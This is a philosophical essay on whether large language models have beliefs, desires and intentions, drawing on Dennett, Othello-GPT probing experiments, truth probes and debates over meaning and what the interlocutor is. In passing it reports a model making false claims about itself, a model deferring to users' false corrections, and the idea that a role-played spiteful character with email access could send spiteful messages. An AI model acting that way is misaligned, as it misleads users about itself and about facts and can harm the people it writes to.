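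Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be too large. Even if there were only ten sensible choices for each word, a conversation of 1,000 words could go in $10^{1000}$ ways, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. An interpretationist can therefore say that, in practice, a long, sensible conversation is excellent evidence of something more than a stored table. An LLM can't be such a table, because its weights could not hold one.

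But Block's point was about what belief is. If the machine existed, it would behave as if it had beliefs, yet it seems clear that it would have none. This is a serious problem for the view that having beliefs is just behaving in the right way, but much less of one for the view that behaviour is evidence of belief.

### Is belief too cheap?

Interpretationism also seems to attribute mental states to real machines that don't have them, as DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* Theories based on dispositions face the same objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics find a simple version too permissive. On that version, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act to bring it about, so a potted ivy desires light if growing counts as acting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that AI agents built from language models have beliefs and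 desires on every viable interpretationist or dispositional theory, leaving aside those that make conscious experience part of believing. Many of these theories also imply that simpler systems that produce no language have beliefs and desires.

*AI Wellbeing* points out that most theories of belief and desire don't require consciousness. Ruth, for example, still believes that Martin is her friend when she is in a dreamless sleep. If belief and desire did require consciousness, as Himma thinks moral agency does, fewer things would count as having them.

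One reply is that belief comes in degrees. Dennett observed that a thermostat's state is barely about temperature, because someone could connect the same device to a float and use it to control the water level in a tank. If engineers gave it more sensors and more ways of acting, fewer such substitutions would work, and it would make more sense to say that it had beliefs about the heat in a particular room. *AI Wellbeing* attributes a similar view to Eric Schwitzgebel, for whom something with only some of the dispositions of a typical believer is a borderline case. On this reply, calling the thermostat a believer, like calling a man with a few hairs left "not bald", isn't clearly wrong, but no important conclusion should depend on it.

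Another reply requires the states to interact flexibly. Ruth's belief that people work near the valve could lead her to report Martin, warn the cleaner or stay out of the room herself, depending on what else she believed and wanted. The thermostat's state can only switch the heating on. A chess program comes closer to meeting this requirement, at least within chess, because if its designers changed its goal from winning to losing, the same information about the pieces would lead it to different moves. The requirement gives a good reason to exclude the thermostat. But applying it to Block's machine means checking whether the machine has separate states that interact, so adopting it moves an interpretationist some way towards representationalism.

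In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers avoids the dispute by arguing that the LLMs people talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour lets us interpret it as having the corresponding belief. Interpretationists say this is what a belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. Engineers can then ask whether a coding assistant quasi-believes that it is writing for Windows or for Linux without first settling whether it has real beliefs.

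In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) quotes Chalmers's admission that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Congdon objects that the term covers both ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, and modern LLMs, although the two seem different in kind. He also objects that telling an LLM to play a villain can instantly reverse its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about a particular context than psychological states. A defender of the term could answer that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour.

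For moral agency, a greater difficulty is that the term "quasi-belief" leaves the question open. The nurse who unknowingly injected poison is innocent because of what she really believed. If a machine only quasi-believed that a valve was safe, we would still have to decide whether that could excuse it, or whether there was anything to excuse.

### Why an intentional system need not be a moral agent

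Even real beliefs and desires would not make an assistant a moral agent. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett discusses six conditions he thought necessary for being a person in the moral sense, someone who is accountable for their actions and has rights and responsibilities. Three of the conditions are being rational, being something to which people attribute mental states, and being the object of a certain stance. Together, these amount to being an intentional system. The other three are reciprocity, language and a special kind of self-consciousness, and each depends on the one before.

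Reciprocity is the ability to take the intentional stance towards others, so it requires what Dennett calls second-order beliefs or desires, which are about beliefs and desires. An ordinary chess program doesn't need second-order beliefs or desires, because it can look for the best move without modeling its opponent's beliefs. A dog that begs for supper may not need them either, if it treats its owner as a machine that responds to begging with food.

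Dennett discusses a harder case that a correspondent, Peter Ashley, sent him. Ashley was sitting in the only chair his dog was allowed to use, and her whimpering had not got him to move. She went to the front door and scratched at it. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out. But she might simply have learned that scratching brings him to the door, in which case she needed no beliefs about his mind. Dennett thinks a new trick, one she couldn't have learned by repetition, would have been better evidence. Surprisingly, he also attributes second-order states to birds that pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators from their nests, even though the behaviour is instinctive.

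Language requires a still more complicated intention. Dennett relies on Paul Grice's analysis, on which a speaker who means something by an utterance intends her audience to respond, and to do so partly because they recognise that intention. In Dennett's example, a father leaves out china that his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it. He wants her to find out, but he hasn't told her anything, because his plan works even if she never realises that he left it there on purpose. Dennett thinks that speakers usually have Grice's intentions unconsciously. By this standard, an assistant does not communicate just by producing fluent sentences. It would also need intentions about what its readers will recognise.

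Self-consciousness matters because it lets people say what they are doing and why, and lets others argue them into it or out of it. Following Anscombe, Dennett holds that people are responsible for an intentional action only if they were aware of it under the relevant description. Ruth knew she was giving Martin a week, so a colleague could have argued with her about it. She wasn't thinking of herself as endangering the cleaner, but Dennett allows that people are also responsible for the foreseeable consequences of actions they were aware of.

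Dennett finds the same capacity in Harry Frankfurt's account of a person. Frankfurt calls a being a "wanton" if it has desires but never cares which of them moves it to act. An addict who wants heroin but also wants not to act on that desire is not a wanton, even if he gives in every time. To change his desires, he has to reason with himself as he would with someone else, asking what he really wants and offering himself arguments or threats. Dennett thinks that this, unlike the earlier conditions, requires conscious thought. He agrees with Frankfurt that animals and small children are wantons, which would explain why people don't hold them morally responsible even though they want things.

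Dennett regards his six conditions as necessary for being a moral person, but he doesn't claim that they are sufficient. He sees them as ideals that nobody meets completely, so any pass mark would be arbitrary. He also thinks that when someone knowingly and freely does wrong, the evidence of their guilt is a reason to doubt that they are a person at all, presumably because knowingly doing wrong is itself a failure of rationality. Taken literally, this would mean that the most deliberate wrongdoers can't be blamed. It is more plausible that people can be rational enough to be responsible for their actions without being perfectly rational. Dennett's six conditions don't depend on his view of guilt.

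## Whether language models have beliefs

Dennett's conditions for being a moral person all presuppose an intentional system, so we must first establish whether Ruth's assistant had any beliefs. Interpretationists can look for them in what it wrote, but representationalists also need to know whether anything inside it represented the valve or Martin.

Goldstein and Levinstein begin with this inner question. They look for representations in a network's activations, the numbers it computes for each input, rather than in its weights. Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from rival theories. The state should carry information about the world, help cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, match the structure of what it represents, and result from a process that selected it to represent that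 thing. They argue that LLMs meet all five, though the evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

### Reading a board out of a network

Smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if, given certain background conditions, $P(p \mid s) = 1$. Other philosophers require only that the state make $p$ more likely, so that $P(p \mid s) > P(p)$. Researchers can test for such information with a probe, a small separate program that receives only a network's activations and predicts some fact from them.

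The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own, she turns them to her colour. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

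Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, so each game became a sequence of tokens, such as "F5 D6 C3". They trained a small GPT-type network only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that the training rewarded legal play, not good play. On games it had never seen, the trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

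To check whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on games that began with C5, it still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time. Some positions in those games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only sequences of moves, and none of these sequences were in its training data.

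Next came the probe. The researchers ran the network on many games, copied the 512 numbers that one of its eight layers had computed after a given move, and paired them with the true state of a square. They used 80% of these pairs to train the probe and the rest to test it. If $x$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_1 \operatorname{ReLU}(W_2\, x)\big)$$

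where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are numbers the probe learns, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for black, white and empty. At the seventh layer, the probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares. Guessing "empty" every time would have been wrong about 47% of the time.

A probe is also trained, so its own learning might explain some of the result. To check this, the researchers also probed a network with random weights, and the same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares. Random weights preserve some information about the moves, but the network evidently learned most of how to turn moves into a board during training.

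A simpler linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, had an error rate of at least 20%. This suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form, but the 2023 follow-up reported linear representations in the same network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral. They reported up to 99% accuracy with a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

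Othello-GPT was not trained on English, so it shows what this kind of network can learn but not what ChatGPT has learned. For ordinary language models, Goldstein and Levinstein cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained probes on Llama-2's activations as it processed the names of places and events. Using only these activations, the probes could recover roughly where the places were and when the events happened.

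### Changing the board from inside

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose Othello-GPT stored only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could still work out the board from that list, using rules it had learned during its own training. Or the network might contain the board as a by-product that had no effect on its predictions.

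To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the activations and watched what happened to the predictions. They took a position in which, say, square E6 held a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe read E6 as black and every other square as before. If $B'$ is the board they wanted and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the probe's reading fits it, each small adjustment was

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

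where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on earlier, unaltered activations and partly undo the change. Then they let the network finish its computation. Turning over one disc changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions shifted to suit the altered board. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

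The same method works on language. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If editing the internal state that seems to mark "these" as plural makes "apple" more likely, the model was using that state. More recent studies trace whole chains of such states. In 2025, researchers tracing these chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for the rhyming word became active before it began the line ending in that word. They also found that the same core features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese.

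These results meet Fodor's requirement that representations help cause behaviour, at least for the states researchers have examined. Nobody has run such a test on the reply to Ruth, but in principle someone could look for a state that represents people as working near the valve, switch it off, and see whether the advice changes.

### Reasoning, structure and selection

Fodor also required that representations interact as they do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence that language models meet this requirement is mixed. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, GPT-4's judgments about whether an object was a mop depended more on what it was made of and how it was used than on why it was made, as people's judgments do. They also report failures. Some models that have learned a fact in the form "A is B" can't produce it in the form "B is A". GPT-4o and similar models failed on simple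 variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what two people know of a third person's birthday. Networks trained on navigation tasks had internal maps that were only partly coherent.

Some researchers think even Othello-GPT works out its next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules, each for a particular arrangement of discs, rather than a few general principles. A person who played that way would know where the discs were but would hardly be reasoning about them. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations exist but depend heavily on context.

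The structural condition requires a model's concepts to relate to one another as the things they represent do, much as distances on a map correspond to distances in a town. Patel and Pavlick tested this in GPT-3, which had no access to images, by giving it grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples labelled only with northerly and easterly directions, it could correctly label southerly and westerly ones. Examples of reds likewise helped it match the names of blues to their numerical colour codes. The model's concepts seem to be related in the right way, but this can't settle what they are about, since one map might fit two towns with the same layout.

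The last condition comes from theories in which a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving things, and natural selection preserved it because it helped them catch flies. Training also preserves what works, by adjusting a model's weights to reduce prediction errors. Unlike natural selection, training doesn't depend on random mutation, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter.

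What the process selects for matters more. A toad that misjudges where flies are goes hungry, but a model in its first phase of training is not penalized for being wrong about the world if the text is wrong in the same way. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, predicting the myth reduces the model's error. The resulting states might therefore have the function of tracking what people write. Later training can counter this by rewarding correct answers, but only on subjects where the raters know the correct answer.

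### Does anything inside mark a sentence as true?

Ruth can represent the valve as tested without believing that it was, for example when she is wondering whether it was tested or reading a record she knows to be false. If a model has beliefs, its internal states should differ between claims it takes to be true and claims it merely processes.

Several teams have looked for such a difference by probing a model's activations as it processes true and false sentences. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already examined two of these methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) and found that the probes failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to statements containing "not". A signal that marked truth should still do so when "not" is added, because negating a false sentence makes it true.

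Their wider criticism is that a probe can succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also more familiar and more widely accepted than "Rome is the capital of France", so a probe trained on such sentences could be detecting truth, familiarity or popularity. Better tests would use sentences whose truth and popularity differ, such as widespread myths, and then alter the signal to see whether the model's answers change accordingly. Levinstein and Herrmann still thought that whether LLMs have beliefs was a largely empirical question, and that the common arguments against LLM beliefs were mistaken too.

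### Consistency, revision and self-reports

For an interpretationist, whether a model has beliefs depends on whether its answers are coherent. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald give an example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* Someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu. The model replies that Lu teaches students, does research and reads French. A full explanation of these answers would involve billions of weights, but the short description "it believes that Lu is a professor of French history" predicts most of them.

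Even an invented claim can fit this pattern. If a model answers without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, it will probably also answer that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if its later answers about Lu kept contradicting one another, attributing the belief to the model would not help predict its answers, and an interpretationist would have to withdraw the attribution.

Models do contradict themselves. Murray Shanahan and others have observed that slightly rewording a question can produce a very different answer, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have minds. Some of the variation comes from sampling, but the probabilities used in sampling are not degrees of belief. A 60% chance of writing a sentence isn't the same as 60% confidence that it is true, because the probability can also depend on whether the sentence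 is rude or long-winded.

Another proposed requirement for belief is the ability to revise it in response to evidence. Grace Helton argues that anyone who believes something ought to give it up when the evidence against it is strong enough, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do, so only something that can revise its states has beliefs. An LLM's weights don't change in use, which seems to disqualify it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that its activations do change. In one study, GPT-2 got better at a task as it saw more examples in the prompt, much as an ideal reasoner would when inferring what the examples had in common. If this reply is right, the states an LLM can revise last only as long as the conversation. People also forget things, but they seldom forget everything they learned in a conversation as soon as it ends.

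However, changing an answer is weak evidence of revising a belief. Cappelen and Dever (2025) mention in *Going Whole Hog* that when a user corrects ChatGPT for naming the wrong author of a book, it admits the mistake and thanks the user. An assistant that accepted a false correction just as quickly would be deferring to the user rather than the evidence. To tell whether an assistant is revising a belief or deferring, a tester would have to vary the quality of the evidence while keeping the user equally insistent.

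Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains why asking a model what it believes would prove little. People constantly write about their thoughts and feelings, so a network trained to continue their text would do the same whether or not it had any. Some of the things models say about themselves are also plainly false. When the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending-machine business in its offices in 2025, Claude claimed to have visited an address in person and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Shevlin concludes only that models' self-reports are poor evidence of mental states, not that models have none.

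### Octopuses, parrots and memorised answers

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a very intelligent octopus that taps the undersea cable two people on separate islands use to exchange messages. It learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can pass for one of the people. Then the other describes a catapult she has invented and asks for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus wouldn't know what she was talking about, because it has never seen a catapult or even a tree, and that a model trained only on text would be in the same position.

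Goldstein and Levinstein aren't sure what the octopus could represent, but they doubt that its lack of direct contact with the world is decisive. Text about cats exists because there are cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's activations, though it is longer than the one that runs through an eye. A thing can also represent something that didn't cause it. A falling barometer represents a coming storm because low pressure causes both. A capable enough listener might also work out what sort of world would produce the messages it receives, as physicists form hypotheses about particles they can't see. The objection also no longer fits many current models, which process images as well as text.

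According to the "stochastic parrots" argument, named after a 2021 paper by Bender and others, language models have no need to represent anything because they are trained to continue text plausibly. The premise is true of the first phase of training, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Representing the board helps a model predict Othello moves, and grasping some physics would help it predict a physics textbook.

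People often put the argument more loosely, saying that an LLM is "just autocomplete". Cappelen and Dever reply that a banknote is made of dyed linen and cotton and is still worth a hundred dollars. Shevlin makes a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. One can describe how people sense temperature by what the process is for, by how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or by which nerves carry the signals, and all three descriptions can be true at once. Likewise, "it predicts the next token" may be a complete description at one level and leave open whether "it believes the valve is untested" is true at another.

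Still, this defence works better for some mental states than for others. Shevlin contrasts "shallow" concepts, which apply to anything that works in roughly the right way, with "deep" ones, which depend on particular mechanisms. Nausea is deep because it involves a specific kind of body. He thinks belief and desire are relatively shallow, but a representationalist would disagree.

The memorisation objection is that models only store answers. They do store a great many, but the Othello test with the missing opening shows that at least one network did more. In another experiment, researchers watched a network change from memorising answers to using a rule. They trained it on clock arithmetic, in which the numbers start again after reaching a limit, so that on a twelve-hour clock 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it had memorised the training problems, answering all of them correctly but doing badly on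 new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new problems too. The researchers examined the network's workings and found that it now placed the numbers on a circle and added by moving round it, and that it had discarded what it had memorised. Training strongly favours finding the rule when a small network has only one task. A large model that has read many discussions of friends who break safety rules may have less need of a rule when it answers Ruth.

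### Libraries and invented names

Alison Gopnik has suggested that LLMs are a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know without knowing anything themselves. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. A photocopied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because its words were copied from words that somebody wrote about him. They call this derivative meaning, and argue that new sentences can have it too. For example, a program that swaps the names in existing sentences could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it gets its meaning from the words and structure of existing sentences.

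They then raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had used the name for him before, it can't have inherited that reference from the training data. Philosophers usually explain what a new name refers to by the speaker's intention to use it for a particular person, but according to bibliotechnism, LLMs have no intentions.

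Lederman and Mahowald think the invented name would refer to Robespierre even if a machine had produced the prompt by chance, so they don't think its reference depends on a user intending it to refer to whoever fits the description. They also object to the idea that a reader's interpretation is enough. If it were, and a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, its croak would count as a meaningful word, because a listener could learn the next day's weather from it. They conclude that the example provides some evidence that LLMs have beliefs, desires and intentions, but they allow that a bibliotechnist could deny that the invented name refers to anyone.

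That denial is more plausible than it first looks, because the clues would also roughly fit Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and died on the same day. The name could be Robespierre's only if the model had already chosen him, and the finished text doesn't show whether it had, though the methods used on Othello-GPT might. If the model had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the clues, its activations should reveal this, and changing them to represent Saint-Just should change the clues.

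### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattangadi and Schoubye go further than the bibliotechnists in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that LLMs can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, they imagine Sita saying "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes it is the animal, but everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false. So what she meant by "bat" determines what she said, even when her listeners would naturally take her to mean the sports equipment. They argue that this applies to all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. A speaker's intentions needn't be conscious, as long as something like Sita's concept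 of the animal explains why she chose the word.

Their second premise relies on the fact that the token "bat" enters the network as the same list of values, whichever kind of bat the text is about. But as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer then updates those values using the earlier words, so "bat" can end up with different values after "the cricketer picked up his" and after "the cave was home to a". The network can therefore distinguish the two meanings, and its activations might play the same role as Sita's concepts.

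Hattangadi and Schoubye also object that the network handles only numbers, which could just as well encode proteins or the brain activity of a fish. Yet the cells in Sita's brain handle only electrical and chemical signals, and she can still think about bats. In another argument, Hattangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights, so the meanings would make no difference to the model. But the statistics probably couldn't stay the same. If "bat" meant "teapot", people would stop writing that bats sleep in caves, unless the meanings of "sleep" and "caves" changed to match.

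If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right, people supply the meaning when they read a language model's output, as they would if they found an ant's trail that happened to spell out a sentence. Hattangadi and Schoubye call what the reader adds "ersatz meaning". Ruth would have read the advice to wait into a meaningless string of characters, and she would still have waited.

Their conclusion can't serve as separate evidence that LLMs lack beliefs, because one of its premises is that LLMs lack suitable beliefs and intentions. Meaningless output also wouldn't show that there was no mind behind it, since a person who reads French aloud phonetically, without knowing the language, still has beliefs.

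### From answering questions to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever, who think most of this debate starts in the wrong place, begin with what anyone can observe. When a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris." They then argue that some mental capacities imply others. Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions behind them, and intentions involve goals. They conclude that LLMs are full linguistic and cognitive agents, and call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

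The links are hard to reject one at a time. Teachers infer what pupils know from their answers, and someone who accepts that inference for pupils but not for Claude must explain the difference. Cappelen and Dever also warn against treating mistakes as proof of having no mind. Children make things up and insist on absurd claims, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs.

The argument depends mostly on its opening observation, that the model understands the question. A sceptic will say that people observe only a correct answer on a screen, and that "it understands the question" is already an interpretation, which can be wrong. Lederman and Mahowald point out that someone fooled for an hour by ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, might have said the same of it, but a simple table of responses would still have explained its behaviour better.

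Cappelen and Dever insist that they are offering evidence of mental states, not a definition, so they can accept that further facts might overturn it. The evidence would presumably be overturned if a system turned out to be Block's imaginary machine, which has every sensible conversation stored in advance. Their argument therefore depends on what is inside ChatGPT after all, and the studies of activations support it by making a mechanism like Block's less likely.

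### How far the case reaches on each theory

Interpretationism offers the strongest case that language models have beliefs, but the case has to be made topic by topic. Attributing beliefs to a model explains its behaviour well on topics where its answers stay consistent when someone rewords the question and it draws the obvious consequences, as in the example of Lu, but not where rewording reverses the answer. On Stalnaker's version, nothing can have beliefs without also having desires, so a model that wanted nothing would have no beliefs, however consistent its answers were.

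A representationalist can accept that some networks contain states that carry information and help produce behaviour. The Othello experiments are good evidence of this, and work on larger models also suggests it. It is less clear that these states work as beliefs, because the reasoning that uses them is uneven and nobody has yet found a reliable internal mark of what a model takes to be true. Goldstein and Levinstein claim only that LLMs represent the world, and leave open whether LLMs have beliefs.

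None of this evidence gives Searle a reason to change his view. Even if every probe were perfect, he would regard activations, and the changes researchers make to them, as just more symbols in the Chinese room. People who think belief requires consciousness can also remain unconvinced, since neither the probes nor the consistency tests were designed to detect consciousness.

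## Whether language models have desires and intentions

Desire is harder to establish than belief. If a model answers related questions consistently, that is some evidence of a belief, and researchers can look for a matching state in its activations. A desire is a disposition to bring something about, so the evidence for it has to come from many situations that call for different means, rather than from a single reply. For example, if Ruth wants to spare Martin, she will phone him when he ignores her message, and she will stop waiting if she learns that an inspector is coming tomorrow.

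Failing to find desires would also weaken the case for beliefs, since on Stalnaker's definition nothing has one without the other.

### Acting through text

Goldstein and Levinstein consider two reasons to doubt that LLMs have the right dispositions to act. One is that an LLM can do little besides produce text, which seems a poor way to carry out complex plans. They answer that some models can do more, such as Google's PaLM-E, which controls a robotic limb that can pick out a bag of potato chips from a counter when a user asks for it. They also think text is enough, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires.

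Games provide some evidence that language models have desires and intentions. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. Mei and colleagues (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT play both roles. After playing the responder, the older version made higher offers as proposer. The GPT-4 version made the same offers, but after playing the proposer it asked for a smaller share as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests an ability to use game theory with other players. The evidence is modest because the earlier round was part of the text the model was continuing, and could have changed its next output even if the model had no strategy.

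AI agents that write software are better evidence of desires. They break a large objective into smaller ones, write a plan, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a test fails. Using varied means to reach one end is what a desire should produce. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The user sets the objective. Each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, unless someone has added a way to store memories. And according to Raphaël Millière, current training creates shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Training, hidden instructions and the user's request all influence what the agent does, with no clear order of priority, so what looks like one desire may be a mix of these influences.

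Their other reason for doubt is instability, which weakens the case for desires more than it weakened the case for beliefs. If a slight rewording changes what a model seems to be trying to achieve, no single goal explains its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to beat the user at chess and another wants to write a poem. The second is that one goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. On that hypothesis, Ruth got gentle advice because she seemed to want it, and a safety inspector would have got sterner advice. But almost any answer pleases somebody, so the hypothesis needs to predict which answers a model will avoid.

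Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the data on action are inconclusive. They expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, while its behaviour gives interpretationists much less evidence than a person's does.

One such inspection found something like an intention. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) revisit the finding that Claude settles on a rhyme before it begins the line. In one poem, the rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" was "rabbit", and the feature for that word steered the words leading up to it. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the feature performs essential functions of an intention, since it comes before the action, directs it and causes the result it represents. It is a very small intention, though, lasting only one line, whereas Ruth's plan to give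 Martin a week lasts through several nights' sleep and she can explain what it is for. Nor does anything in the experiment show that the model wanted anything from the poem.

### The chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to LLMs as possible but still concludes that they have almost no desires. He adopts Dennett's intentional stance, which he thinks justifies crediting ChatGPT 3.5 with many beliefs. For example, when he questioned it about the novelist Balzac, its answers were consistent with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine.

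Frankish finds it implausible that LLMs have communicative desires, such as the desire to inform or to warn. The intentional stance attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. An animal short of water, for example, ought to want a drink. An LLM doesn't have to keep itself alive, reproduce or win anyone's cooperation, so informing a user does nothing for it. Yet anyone who treats an LLM as a speaker seems forced to credit it with communicative desires, because people usually answer questions to inform someone, and talking without wanting to achieve anything by it would be pointless.

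He resolves this by attributing one desire to LLMs, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must respond cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He compares this with a chess computer, which makes its moves only because it wants to play chess. He concludes that LLMs are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and hardly any desires. In his view, they don't assert, advise or warn. If he is right, the assistant only made a move in the chat game, which Ruth took as advice to wait.

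A lack of needs isn't enough to show that language models have no communicative desires. A chess computer has no needs either, yet Frankish credits it with a desire because doing so helps to predict its moves. Communicative desires can therefore be ruled out only if attributing them to a model adds nothing to predictions of its behavior. That may be true, but wanting to give people truthful and relevant answers is very close to wanting to inform them, and an interpretationist will struggle to say what the difference is.

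Frankish also asks why we shouldn't say that people are only playing the chat game. He answers that a person's talk is part of a vast web of other behaviour, which the game would not explain. This makes his conclusion less secure for AI agents, because they can do more than chat. An agent might find the forged entry, write to the safety office and check the next morning whether anyone has replied. Its behaviour is still much narrower than a person's, but a desire to get the valve tested would predict actions that a desire to converse would not.

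### Whose desires?

The word "it" has been ambiguous so far. It could refer to the network, to one of the many conversations the network runs at once, or to a character, such as the assistant or a villain the assistant plays on request. Whether its desires are stable depends on which of these is meant.

One candidate is the trained network, the set of weights that serves every user. Chalmers, who speaks only of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, rejects it. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons are that the network is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies too much across contexts to fit any one set of desires. The network that told Ruth to wait may at the same moment be telling someone else to report a colleague immediately.

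Another candidate for what has the desires is a single running copy of the network, meaning the particular hardware that runs it. The desires would then belong to a physical thing, but they would be no more stable. A data centre in New York might process Ruth's first message and one in Texas her second, and the machines in both would also handle messages from strangers. Congdon thinks the search for the physical thing we talk to fails.

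Chalmers identifies the thing we talk to by the conversation it takes part in. One candidate is a virtual instance, which is a network's processing of a single conversation, wherever the hardware is. But companies sometimes switch a conversation from one network to another, for example to a model that produces more intermediate reasoning. Chalmers therefore favours a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. He thinks the thing we talk to should be a unified system that really processes the messages, lasts through the conversation and has coherent quasi-desires that match the ones it appears to have. A thread meets these standards fairly well, and it fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that the chess player and the poet are different agents.

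The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that nothing lasts through a conversation with a language model the way a mind would. He says that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of the computation with the next, and that users who think they are talking to a continuing someone suffer from a "persisting interlocutor illusion". An online essay, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, disputes this, as do Beckmann and Butlin. They point out that a network stores the results of its computations on earlier tokens and draws on them for later ones. In Llama 3 70B, which is fairly small by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such connections. These connections can carry the plan to end a line on "rabbit", for example, though their number alone doesn't make them mental.

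The same mechanism gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread. If a different network took over halfway through the line, it would have to reread the text and compute its own internal states, and might end the line on "habit" instead. They think a conversation that changes networks contains two successive minds.

The remaining candidate for having desires is the character a network plays. On the role-play account that Murray Shanahan and others developed, a network can continue a text as whichever character suits the context, such as a physician or a villain, and the assistant is another such character. An actor playing Macbeth says he wants the crown without wanting it. Similarly, the words "I want to help you" would express the character's desire and not the network's. The comparison is imperfect because the actor also has desires of his own, while the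 network may have none. A played desire can still have real effects, since a network that plays a spiteful character and has access to an email account can send people spiteful messages.

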